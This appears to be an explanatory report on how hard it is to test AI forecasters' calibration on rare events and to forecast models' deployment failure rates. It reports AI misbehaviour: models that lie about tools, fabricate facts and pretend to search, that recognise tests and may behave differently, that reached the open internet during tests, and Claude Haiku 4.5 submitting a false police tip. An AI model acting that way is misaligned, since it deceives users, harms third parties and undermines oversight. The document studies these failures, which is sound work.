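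| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Simple copying therefore cannot explain Cassi's score. Its forecasts were even more accurate than the market prices on the day the forecasts were due, and those prices were more accurate than the ones it had been shown. The superforecasters had seen a price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But 442 of the 527 entrants did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entrants tested.

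FRI had already disclosed that seeing the price helps, and it publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes the models that saw it. It also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions with quantile answers. Those questions could provide some evidence about tails.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this single outcome favours the superforecasters' forecast over the market's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

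Copying market prices matters more for rare events than the ranking suggests. If a model repeats a market price of 2%, the outcome mostly tests the market's calibration rather than the model's. Most people who ask a model about a rare risk, such as the failure of a particular supplier, have no market price to give it. The baseline models' results without prices may be closer to that situation, and they were hardly better than answering 50% every time.

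### A near-tie at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a live tournament called FutureEval three times a year. AI bots compete on several hundred questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers some of them too. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares this bot team with the Pros.

Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). In spring they had led by 1.25 points, and a year earlier by 20. In July, before the spring results were out, Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had always won by a large margin.

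For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. If the bots give an event a 40% chance, the Pros give it 50%, and it happens, the bots lose 100 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 22 points.

How strongly a p-value of 0.935 supports a tie depends on how precisely the tournament measured the difference. Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the Pros to a lead of about 6 points for the bots. The summer tournament had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 9 points, and it would usually have missed one of 3 points.

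The spring tournament was more precise. Over 99 shared questions, Metaculus's 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the Pros to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, and Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie. The interval implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference would therefore require about 2,600 shared questions, or almost nine years of tournaments.

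Errors on rare events are usually smaller than that. If the bots give 0.1% to events with a true probability of 0.5%, and the Pros give the correct figure, the Pros gain an average of 0.41 points on each such question. If one question in ten is like this, the error adds an average of only 0.04 points per question to the Pros' lead. In most seasons none of these events happens, but when one does, the bots lose 161 points to the Pros on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 1.6 points per question, more than the Pros' lead in either season.

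Many bots also avoid very small probabilities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners keep their forecasts between a minimum and a maximum. These limits protect a bot from a huge loss on a single question. However, the tournament then cannot test any forecasts below the minimum that the underlying model would have produced, although someone who uses that model directly would see them.

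Publication further delays detection. The spring tournament began on 7 January 2026, its last questions resolved in May, and the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, appeared on 2 September. Readers of the analysis might not have learned of an error in the first forecasts for almost eight months, even if there had been enough questions to reveal it.

### Low forecasts in Prophet Arena and KalshiBench

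Prophet Arena has many more outcomes. It takes 20 new events a day from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and gives every model the same news articles and market prices. Models forecast each event several times, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the closing time, until closing is near. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 23 model versions on 1,367 events, 76% of them about sports. It left out forecasts from the last three hours before closing, when fresh news matters more than judgement.

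An event can include many yes-or-no questions, such as one for each team that could win a championship. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 questions, an average of 53 per event. Where only one answer can be right, most questions must have small probabilities, so the dataset could be a good source of low forecasts. But the questions within an event are not independent. If a model knows nothing about 50 equally plausible candidates and gives each a 2% chance, its forecasts will still match the observed frequency, because exactly one of the 50 will win.

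Yang and colleagues compared the reliability diagrams of the best and worst calibrated models. The diagrams were similar in the middle, but the best calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, did much better in the 0–10% and 90–100% bins, where it was almost always right. This shows that models differ in how well they handle near-certain cases and that a live test can detect the difference. But the 0–10% bin is too wide to show whether o3's 1% forecasts were well calibrated.

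Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know*, tests models on KalshiBench and gives the number of forecasts in each bin. KalshiBench has 300 Kalshi questions that resolved over 46 days in October and November 2025. The test is not strictly live, because Nel collected questions that had already resolved and relied on the models' stated cutoffs to rule out leaks. The models received each question and its rules but no news.

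Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 forecasts below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. About two of these events should have happened, but seven did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the events independent, seven or more would happen only 0.3% of the time. This is a calibration error even though the model lacked news, because a forecaster who knows little about recent events should give less extreme probabilities. The result may not apply to models that can search the web.

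The other four models' results are hard to interpret. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave more than 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the events happened, yet 65% of its answers were correct, so it must often have answered "no" while giving a high number. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, so it would have reported a 3% chance of "yes" as 97%. The counts for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show a similar mismatch, while those for Claude Opus 4.5 are nearly consistent. Much of the severe overconfidence that Nel reports for the other four models may therefore come from their giving confidence in their answers instead of the probability of "yes".

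### How long it would take to test low forecasts

Yang et al. and Nel both use ten equal bins, so their results do not show how many forecasts were below 5% or 1%, or how often those events happened. *The copier line* found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, but it did not count prices near 0 and prices near 100% separately.

This is enough for a rough estimate of the detection lag. About 3,200 market questions resolved in the 25 months after the first round, or almost 130 a month. If half had extreme prices, at most about 60 a month were below 5%, and the true number is lower because some of the extreme prices were above 95%. Suppose that a model's forecasts are about as extreme as the market's and, as a guess, that a quarter of those 60, or 15 a month, are below 1%.

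| Stated | True | Forecasts for 20 to 1 | Outcomes a month | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | 23 | 60 | 12 days |
| 3% | 6% | 250 | 60 | 4 months |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 150 | 15 | 10 months |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1,500 | 15 | over 8 years |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 740 | 15 | 4 years |

ForecastBench could thus reveal a large error in forecasts around 3% within weeks. For forecasts below 1%, it could detect a fivefold error within one to four years, but probably couldn't detect a twofold error while the model was still in use. These times exclude the wait for the first outcomes, and they would be longer if outcomes shared a cause.

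Adding models does not help much. The 423,396 forecasts in *The copier line* concern only a few thousand questions, and models tend to be wrong about the same ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future*, tested six models on resolved Polymarket questions. On events after the Claude models' estimated cutoffs, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62, and 0.75 among the four Claude models. With a correlation of 0.62, six models provide about as much information about the typical model's score as 1.5 independent ones would.

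More questions would make calibration errors on rare events easier to detect. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts from four platforms and found that market prices were well calibrated. If 1% of those contracts had a price near 0.1%, they would provide 10,000 outcomes, enough to detect even a twofold error if the outcomes were independent. AI models could forecast that many questions cheaply, but most contracts on such platforms concern subjects that people like to trade.

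### Questions that settle quickly

Organisers prefer questions with short deadlines because they want results soon. A typical FutureEval question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Tesla publishes this figure every quarter, so a model can start from a long series of past values. For the risk of a pandemic or a banking crisis, a model has few past cases and must judge how far conditions have changed since they occurred. Good calibration on questions like the Tesla one is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on rare events.

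Many short questions also have low probabilities simply because little time is left. If a government has shown no sign of falling, the chance that it falls within ten days is tiny, and a model can get this right by predicting no change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible advice for short questions, but a model that follows it can do well on them even if it can't distinguish a 20% risk of the government falling over ten years from an 80% risk.

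Just as with monthly questions about bank failures, dividing a long-term risk into short questions does not reduce the observation time needed. If a model puts a country's annual risk of a banking crisis at 1% when the true risk is 5%, detecting the error takes 73 year-long forecasts or about 2,700 ten-day ones. Both add up to 73 or 74 years of observation, for example one year in each of 73 countries. A simulated world such as ForecastBench-Sim can generate those years quickly, but only for events in the simulation.

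Prophet Arena provides some evidence that skill changes with the forecast horizon. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them as the closing time approached. These horizons were short compared with those of most catastrophic risks, so the pattern may not hold over several years.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, partly to find out whether people who are accurate on short-term questions hold particular views about long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first group of questions to resolve. Such a study can show whether accurate short-term forecasters give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than others, but not whether those long-term estimates are right.

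Calibration can also vary by subject. The study of a million contracts found good calibration overall, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts came from people, but the same problem could go unnoticed in a test of AI models that is 76% sports.

### Events that settle early

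Early resolution, which leaks answers in backtests, also makes correct forecasts look too low in live tests. If a question asks whether a bank will fail this year, a failure in March resolves it immediately, but survival can't resolve it until the year ends. Events are therefore overrepresented among the questions resolved so far.

Suppose a tester asks 100 new questions at the start of every month. Each question is about an event that has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and the model correctly forecasts 1%. The table shows what the tester would find on average.

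| Time since the start | Questions past their deadline | Events among them | Events in questions still open to a later deadline | Apparent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.2% |
| 18 months | 700 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.8% |
| 36 months | 2,500 | 25 | 5.5 | 1.2% |

A question can resolve before its deadline only if the event happens, so the apparent event frequency is 100% until the first deadline passes. After 18 months, a tester might count 13 events among about 700 resolved questions, where the model's forecasts implied seven. A count that high would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if all the questions had reached their deadlines, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model understates the risk. The bias is worst early on, when testers are most eager for results, and fades as more questions pass their deadlines.

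*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, December 2025) described this effect. It does not arise for scheduled events such as elections, whose outcomes arrive at a fixed time. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. At each check before the last deadline, the events had happened more often than forecast. The forecasts matched the diagonal of the reliability diagram only once every deadline had passed.

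The effect also appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. For 35 of the questions, the deadline was still in the future, so the event must already have happened. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. These 35 questions were only 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

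A shift of 1.47 points hardly matters for a forecast of 50%. If it applied equally to forecasts of 1%, events that happened 1% of the time would appear to happen about 2.5% of the time. Lehmann's figure is an average over all forecasts, so the shift for the lowest ones could be larger or smaller. The bias can also hide an error, because a model that overstates a risk may look calibrated when the early events are included.

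KalshiBench could also have this problem. Nel chose questions by when they closed. If some had later deadlines but closed early because the event happened, including them would have inflated the count of seven events among Claude Opus 4.5's 36 low forecasts.

As in backtests, the remedy is to include only questions whose deadlines have passed. Metaculus adjusts for this problem in its public track record. This requires a longer wait, which can be extreme when deadlines are distant. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the survey had put the 30-year chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Areas where nothing has happened yet cannot count as correct forecasts until 2038, so an earlier tally would include apparent failures like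 Ridgecrest but leave those areas out.

Lehmann prefers to solve this by asking for a probability for each year. Testers could then have compared the forecasts for 2008 to 2019 with the earthquake record for every area, including those with no earthquakes, without waiting for the final deadline.

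## What deployed use reports back about rare failures

When the rare event is a failure by the model itself, every use is a new trial. Popular models get so much use that even very rare failures soon occur, though recognising them usually takes longer.

### A million uses a day

Suppose a developer estimates that a failure occurs once in a million uses, and people use the model a million times a day. If the estimate is right and the uses are independent, the failure has a 63% chance of occurring at least once on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. If the true rate is five in a million, it takes about 740,000 uses, or 18 hours, on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the estimate.

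But the test takes 18 hours only if someone recognises and reports every failure. If people recognise and report only one in a hundred, it takes 74 days, and the developer also has to know the reporting rate. One report every 20 days could mean that five uses in a million fail and people report 1% of the failures, or that one in a million fails and they report 5%.

The developer can have another model, called a grader, read every conversation. Suppose users have about a million conversations a day, one of which contains a real failure, and the grader catches every real failure but wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand. The grader then raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and a person who spends two minutes on each needs about 33 hours to check them.

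### Predicting the worst query

Developers would rather find such failures before release, but ordinary tests are far too small. After 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same queries. Their method uses the fact that a model's answers vary, so a query that the model refuses almost every time may occasionally succeed. It has four steps:

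1. For each test query, the tester estimates the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the failure.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. The highest score among 1,000 queries represents the riskiest query in 1,000, the tenth highest represents the riskiest in 100, and so on. The tester plots the ten highest scores against the logarithms of these numbers and fits a straight line.
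4. The tester extends the line to the number of queries expected in use and converts the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the largest of many values follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight at the top end.

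The line means that when p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. A test that tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no failure.

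Many small risks can add up, as in the example of a million uses a day. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 minus the product of every query's (1 − p), where p is the chance that the query produces a failure.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For several Claude models, they compared forecasts made from small samples of these queries with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

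The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

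Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from token probabilities, but a user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

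The extrapolation fails if people start asking different kinds of questions. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The ten highest scores can also vary by chance, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use, which could warn a developer before the first failure and would adapt better to changes in the queries.

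### Sampling rare answers on purpose

The method needs good estimates of very small elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to get by repetition. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics to this problem. The tester chooses a quantity that defines the failure, estimates how often it takes extreme values, and then studies the extreme answers themselves.

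To reach rare answers, the program cuts an existing answer at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values. This makes rare answers far too common in the sample, so the tester corrects for it afterwards. If the procedure makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its stories would be extremely hard to read. With about the same amount of generated text, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could by simply generating stories repeatedly. For the rarest outcomes, doubling the length of the run still changed some estimates by almost their full value, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of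 the hardest stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, so a developer could catch some of them with a simple filter that counts repetitions.

The program can move towards extreme answers step by step because reading difficulty changes gradually. A dangerous instruction is either there or not, so a tester would need a gradual measure of how close an answer comes to containing one. Dorman and colleagues propose using their method to measure the risk of a few queries precisely and the method of Jones and colleagues to extrapolate to many more, but they have not tested the combination.

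### Forecast and observed failure rates

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of failure rates with the rates observed after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write a replacement. A grader then counted 20 types of failure in these replacements. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the same grader counted these failures in real conversations with it.

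Models can often recognise conventional tests and may behave differently as a result. Using real conversations avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The table shows the five largest errors for GPT-5.4 and five of the others, as failures per 100,000 answers.

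| Type of failure | Forecast | Observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
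| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Across all 20 types, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, which is good for events this rare. But all five errors larger than twofold were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the worst error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold.

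A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each failure would be as common as with the previous model, did about as well. It scored better for 9 of the 20 types and slightly better on average. The simulation was more useful when failure rates changed, beating the simple forecast for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The check was fast because Williams and colleagues had a large sample, about 700,000 graded answers from the second and third weeks after release. By the counting method used for forecasts, exposing the 21-fold error takes only about 4,100 answers on average, and exposing a 1.5-fold error in a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 280,000. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March and looked at the outcomes on 21 April, less than seven weeks later. They improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release, but before they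 saw any outcomes.

These ratios do not reveal the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast and the observed rate are both half of what they should be, so their ratio is unchanged. The comparison therefore tests how well OpenAI predicts the grader's verdicts, which reflect the true failure rates only as far as the grader is accurate. Failure rates also varied over a single model's life, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, so a forecast that is right in the third week may be wrong in the tenth.

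The researchers assumed that their search would find any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a true rate of about one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average and would almost certainly reach ten. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations. However, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would have appeared in the sample less than once on average, although it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion answers. Simulation has the same limit, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

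Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error across three models was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Old public chats are therefore a usable substitute for private data on common chat failures, but they contain few of the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

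### What users do not report

Developers also learn of failures from users, but users mostly report the ones they can see. Suppose a model produces 1,000 obvious failures, of which users report 10%, and 9,000 confident errors, of which they report 0.1%. The developer receives about 100 reports of obvious failures and nine of confident errors. Confident errors make up 90% of the failures but only 8% of the reports.

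The OpenAI data suggest that hidden failures are common. The four most frequent types for GPT-5.4 were fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lies about tools. Users often cannot detect these failures because the answer looks good. When checking for them, the grader could also read the model's full reasoning, which users do not see.

Wrong probabilities are even harder for a user to notice. If a model gives a supplier a 1% chance of failing within a year, the user can't tell from the answer whether 1% is right. The outcome comes months later, and few users go back to report it. Users who had a bad surprise are more likely to do so. Suppose 100,000 users receive correct forecasts of 1%, each about a different event. About 1,000 of the events happen, and 1% of those users report it. Of the other 99,000 users, one in 10,000 reports that nothing happened. The developer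 then has about ten reports of each kind, so the events appear to happen half the time. This is another version of the forecaster's dilemma, and collecting more reports would not remove it.

High volume does not help much either, because a million forecasts about the same few large banks can be checked against only a few outcomes a year. The developer could search its logs for stated probabilities and compare them with public records of bank failures, but privacy limits what it can read. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attachments and everything sent through OpenAI's API. The conversations of a bank or insurer that uses a model to estimate risks would probably be excluded.

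### The false police tip of July 2026

Failures can go unnoticed for months even when a company can read all the records. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and performed them. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

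Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police had not noticed the tip because it had gone to spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

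The log contained the evidence from the first day, but nobody recognised it for almost all of the 72 days. The incident does not measure calibration, because nobody had stated a probability for such an event, and a single case does not give a failure rate without a count of similar test runs.

Searching old logs can be an enormous task. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such a search also finds only behaviour that the searchers thought to look for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, after the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

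## How errors are corrected, and what happens when the model is replaced

Once testers know that a model's probabilities are wrong, users can adjust the numbers before relying on them, or developers can retrain the model. Both corrections require data on outcomes, and most of the available data comes from common events. By the time enough rare events have occurred, the developer has often replaced the model, and it is uncertain how far the old results apply to the new version.

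### Stretching the log-odds

The usual correction, called Platt scaling, works on log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and their logarithm is 0 at 50%, about −0.85 at 30% and about −4.60 at 1%. The corrected probability p′ follows from

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

An analyst chooses the values of a and b that best fit the corrected forecasts to a set of resolved questions. Forecasts move away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards it if a is below 1. If the forecasts are already calibrated, the best fit is a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves them unchanged (*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, 2026).

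*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines ten forecasts from a language model that can search the web. The combined forecasts were too close to 50%, so the researchers set a to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier research. This changes the log-odds of a 30% forecast to −1.47, which is a probability of 18.7%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved the most, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

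The same formula turns a forecast of 1% into 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900. The score is a poor check on whether that is right. The researchers found that their system scored best when a was 2.27, though only modestly better than with √3. With 2.27, a forecast of 30% becomes 12.7%, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.003%, about a twelfth of what √3 gives.

Suppose events forecast at 1% really had a 3% chance. The model understated their risk threefold before the correction with √3 and understates it 86-fold afterward. This raises the expected Brier score by about 0.0005 per forecast. Correcting a 30% forecast to the true probability of 18.7% lowers the expected score by 0.0127, which more than offsets the increase from 26 of the 1% forecasts.

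Fitting a and b to outcomes solves the problem only if many of the outcomes come from the tail. In a set of 950 calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 10% and 90%, plus 50 forecasts of 1%, the 50 supply about 6% of the statistical information about a and 0.3% of the information about b. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) corrects its reference forecasts only after at least 150 questions have resolved. That may be enough for ordinary forecasts, but only one or two events would be expected among 150 forecasts of 1%.

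Some researchers apply the formula to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, which nearly erases the differences between small probabilities. With a = 4 and b = −3, for example, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% become 4.8% and 4.9%.

Platt scaling also keeps forecasts in the same order whenever a is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that it reduced calibration error but hardly changed how well models ranked cases. If a model assigns a sound bank a higher probability of failure than a failing one, Platt scaling with a positive a can't correct the order.

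### A second model that corrects the first

A correction can take into account the question as well as the model's forecast. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) introduced the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that reads the question and another model's forecast. It outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are curves over probabilities from 0 to 1. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain the calibrator is.

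The calibrator learned from 7,824 resolved questions on Metaculus and Polymarket. Training rewarded it for matching both the outcomes and human forecasts, using market prices over time where individual forecasts were not available. A crowd's forecasts indicate how likely an event seemed, which a yes-or-no outcome does not.

The table shows the expected calibration error for forecasts by the open model Qwen3-32B. The last row is for a version of that model that *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained on the outcomes of 5,120 questions written from news articles.

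| Forecasts | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 0.046 | 0.159 |

None of the four correction methods was trained on Kalshi questions, and three of them made calibration on those questions worse than no correction did. A likely reason is that 83% of the events in the main test did not happen, while the Kalshi questions seem to have been more evenly balanced, so a correction trained to lower forecasts would lower them too much. A user's question about whether a particular supplier will fail is also unlike the questions used to train the correction.

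Dai and colleagues report no separate results for low forecasts, and parts of their design limit what the calibrator can learn about such forecasts. To prevent extreme forecasts, they require both parameters of each Beta distribution, α and β, to be above 1. The mean is α/(α + β), so a corrected forecast of 1% needs a β above 99, and one of 0.1% needs a β above 999. The Metaculus forecasts also come in 100 bins, so the calibrator cannot learn from them to distinguish 0.1% from 0.9%.

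### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B to estimate whether its answer to a forecasting question would turn out to be correct. They did not change the model itself.

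The best probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe corrected most of this overconfidence. The improvement came from high confidence levels, because stated confidence below 50% was already nearly calibrated. On questions from Al Jazeera articles, a source outside the training data, the probe's error rose to 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

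These probes predict whether an answer is right. Predicting the probability of an event would require new probes, trained on the same rare outcomes that any other correction needs. The 3,020 test answers came from only 302 questions, far too few to check a 1% probability. Because a probe uses one model's activations, developers would normally have to retrain it for the next version. Outsiders cannot train probes for models whose activations the company keeps private.

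### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model forecasts the same question several times, a program scores each forecast against the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. If the reward is a proper scoring rule, training should in principle produce calibrated forecasts, but a single outcome gives only a noisy estimate of the event's probability.

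*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) measured the effect of this noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A small model rewarded for coming close to the true answer got about 75% of the problems right. In another version, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, using the original answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. A model trained on these draws got about 65% right, slightly less than a model rewarded only for using the correct format.

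When Levy trained models on resolved forecasting questions, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Training on the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions worked much better, and brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model trained this way also learns the market's errors, and most rare risks have no market price.

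The training method compares the rewards for several forecasts of the same question and divides the differences by their standard deviation, which matters especially for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance. In 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't happen and the lowest forecast gets the best reward, while in the remaining case the highest forecast does. Around a forecast of 1%, the Brier score makes the rare upward push 99 times as strong as each downward one, so the two balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them about equally strong, so the more frequent downward pushes drive the forecast towards zero. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets having kept this step, which other researchers had found to harm calibration, and considers the outcome-based results weaker for it.

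Levy also capped the logarithmic score's penalty at 5 to avoid infinite penalties. The cap does little harm when the targets are market prices. If the targets were outcomes, however, forecasting 0% would earn the best expected reward for every event with a true probability below about 1.8%.

In *Future-as-Label*, training on outcomes more than halved the calibration error on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions. It is less clear whether this works better than correcting the forecasts afterwards. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator had a slightly better Brier score, but it was also trained on more questions and on human forecasts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a comparison in which both methods use the same data, model and amount of computing.

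### Penalising errors in the tail

Developers can also add a penalty for tail errors to the quantity that training minimises. In their study of UK wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues used

average CRPS + γ × tail miscalibration,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Tail miscalibration combines the occurrence and severity checks for winds above 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded.

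For a simple statistical model, a penalty with γ = 5 reduced tail miscalibration by 65% but raised overall miscalibration by 187%. The percentage increase was large because the model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than overall calibration worsened. For neural networks, the same penalty improved the tail by only 2% on average, while adding a CRPS restricted to high winds improved it by 49%.

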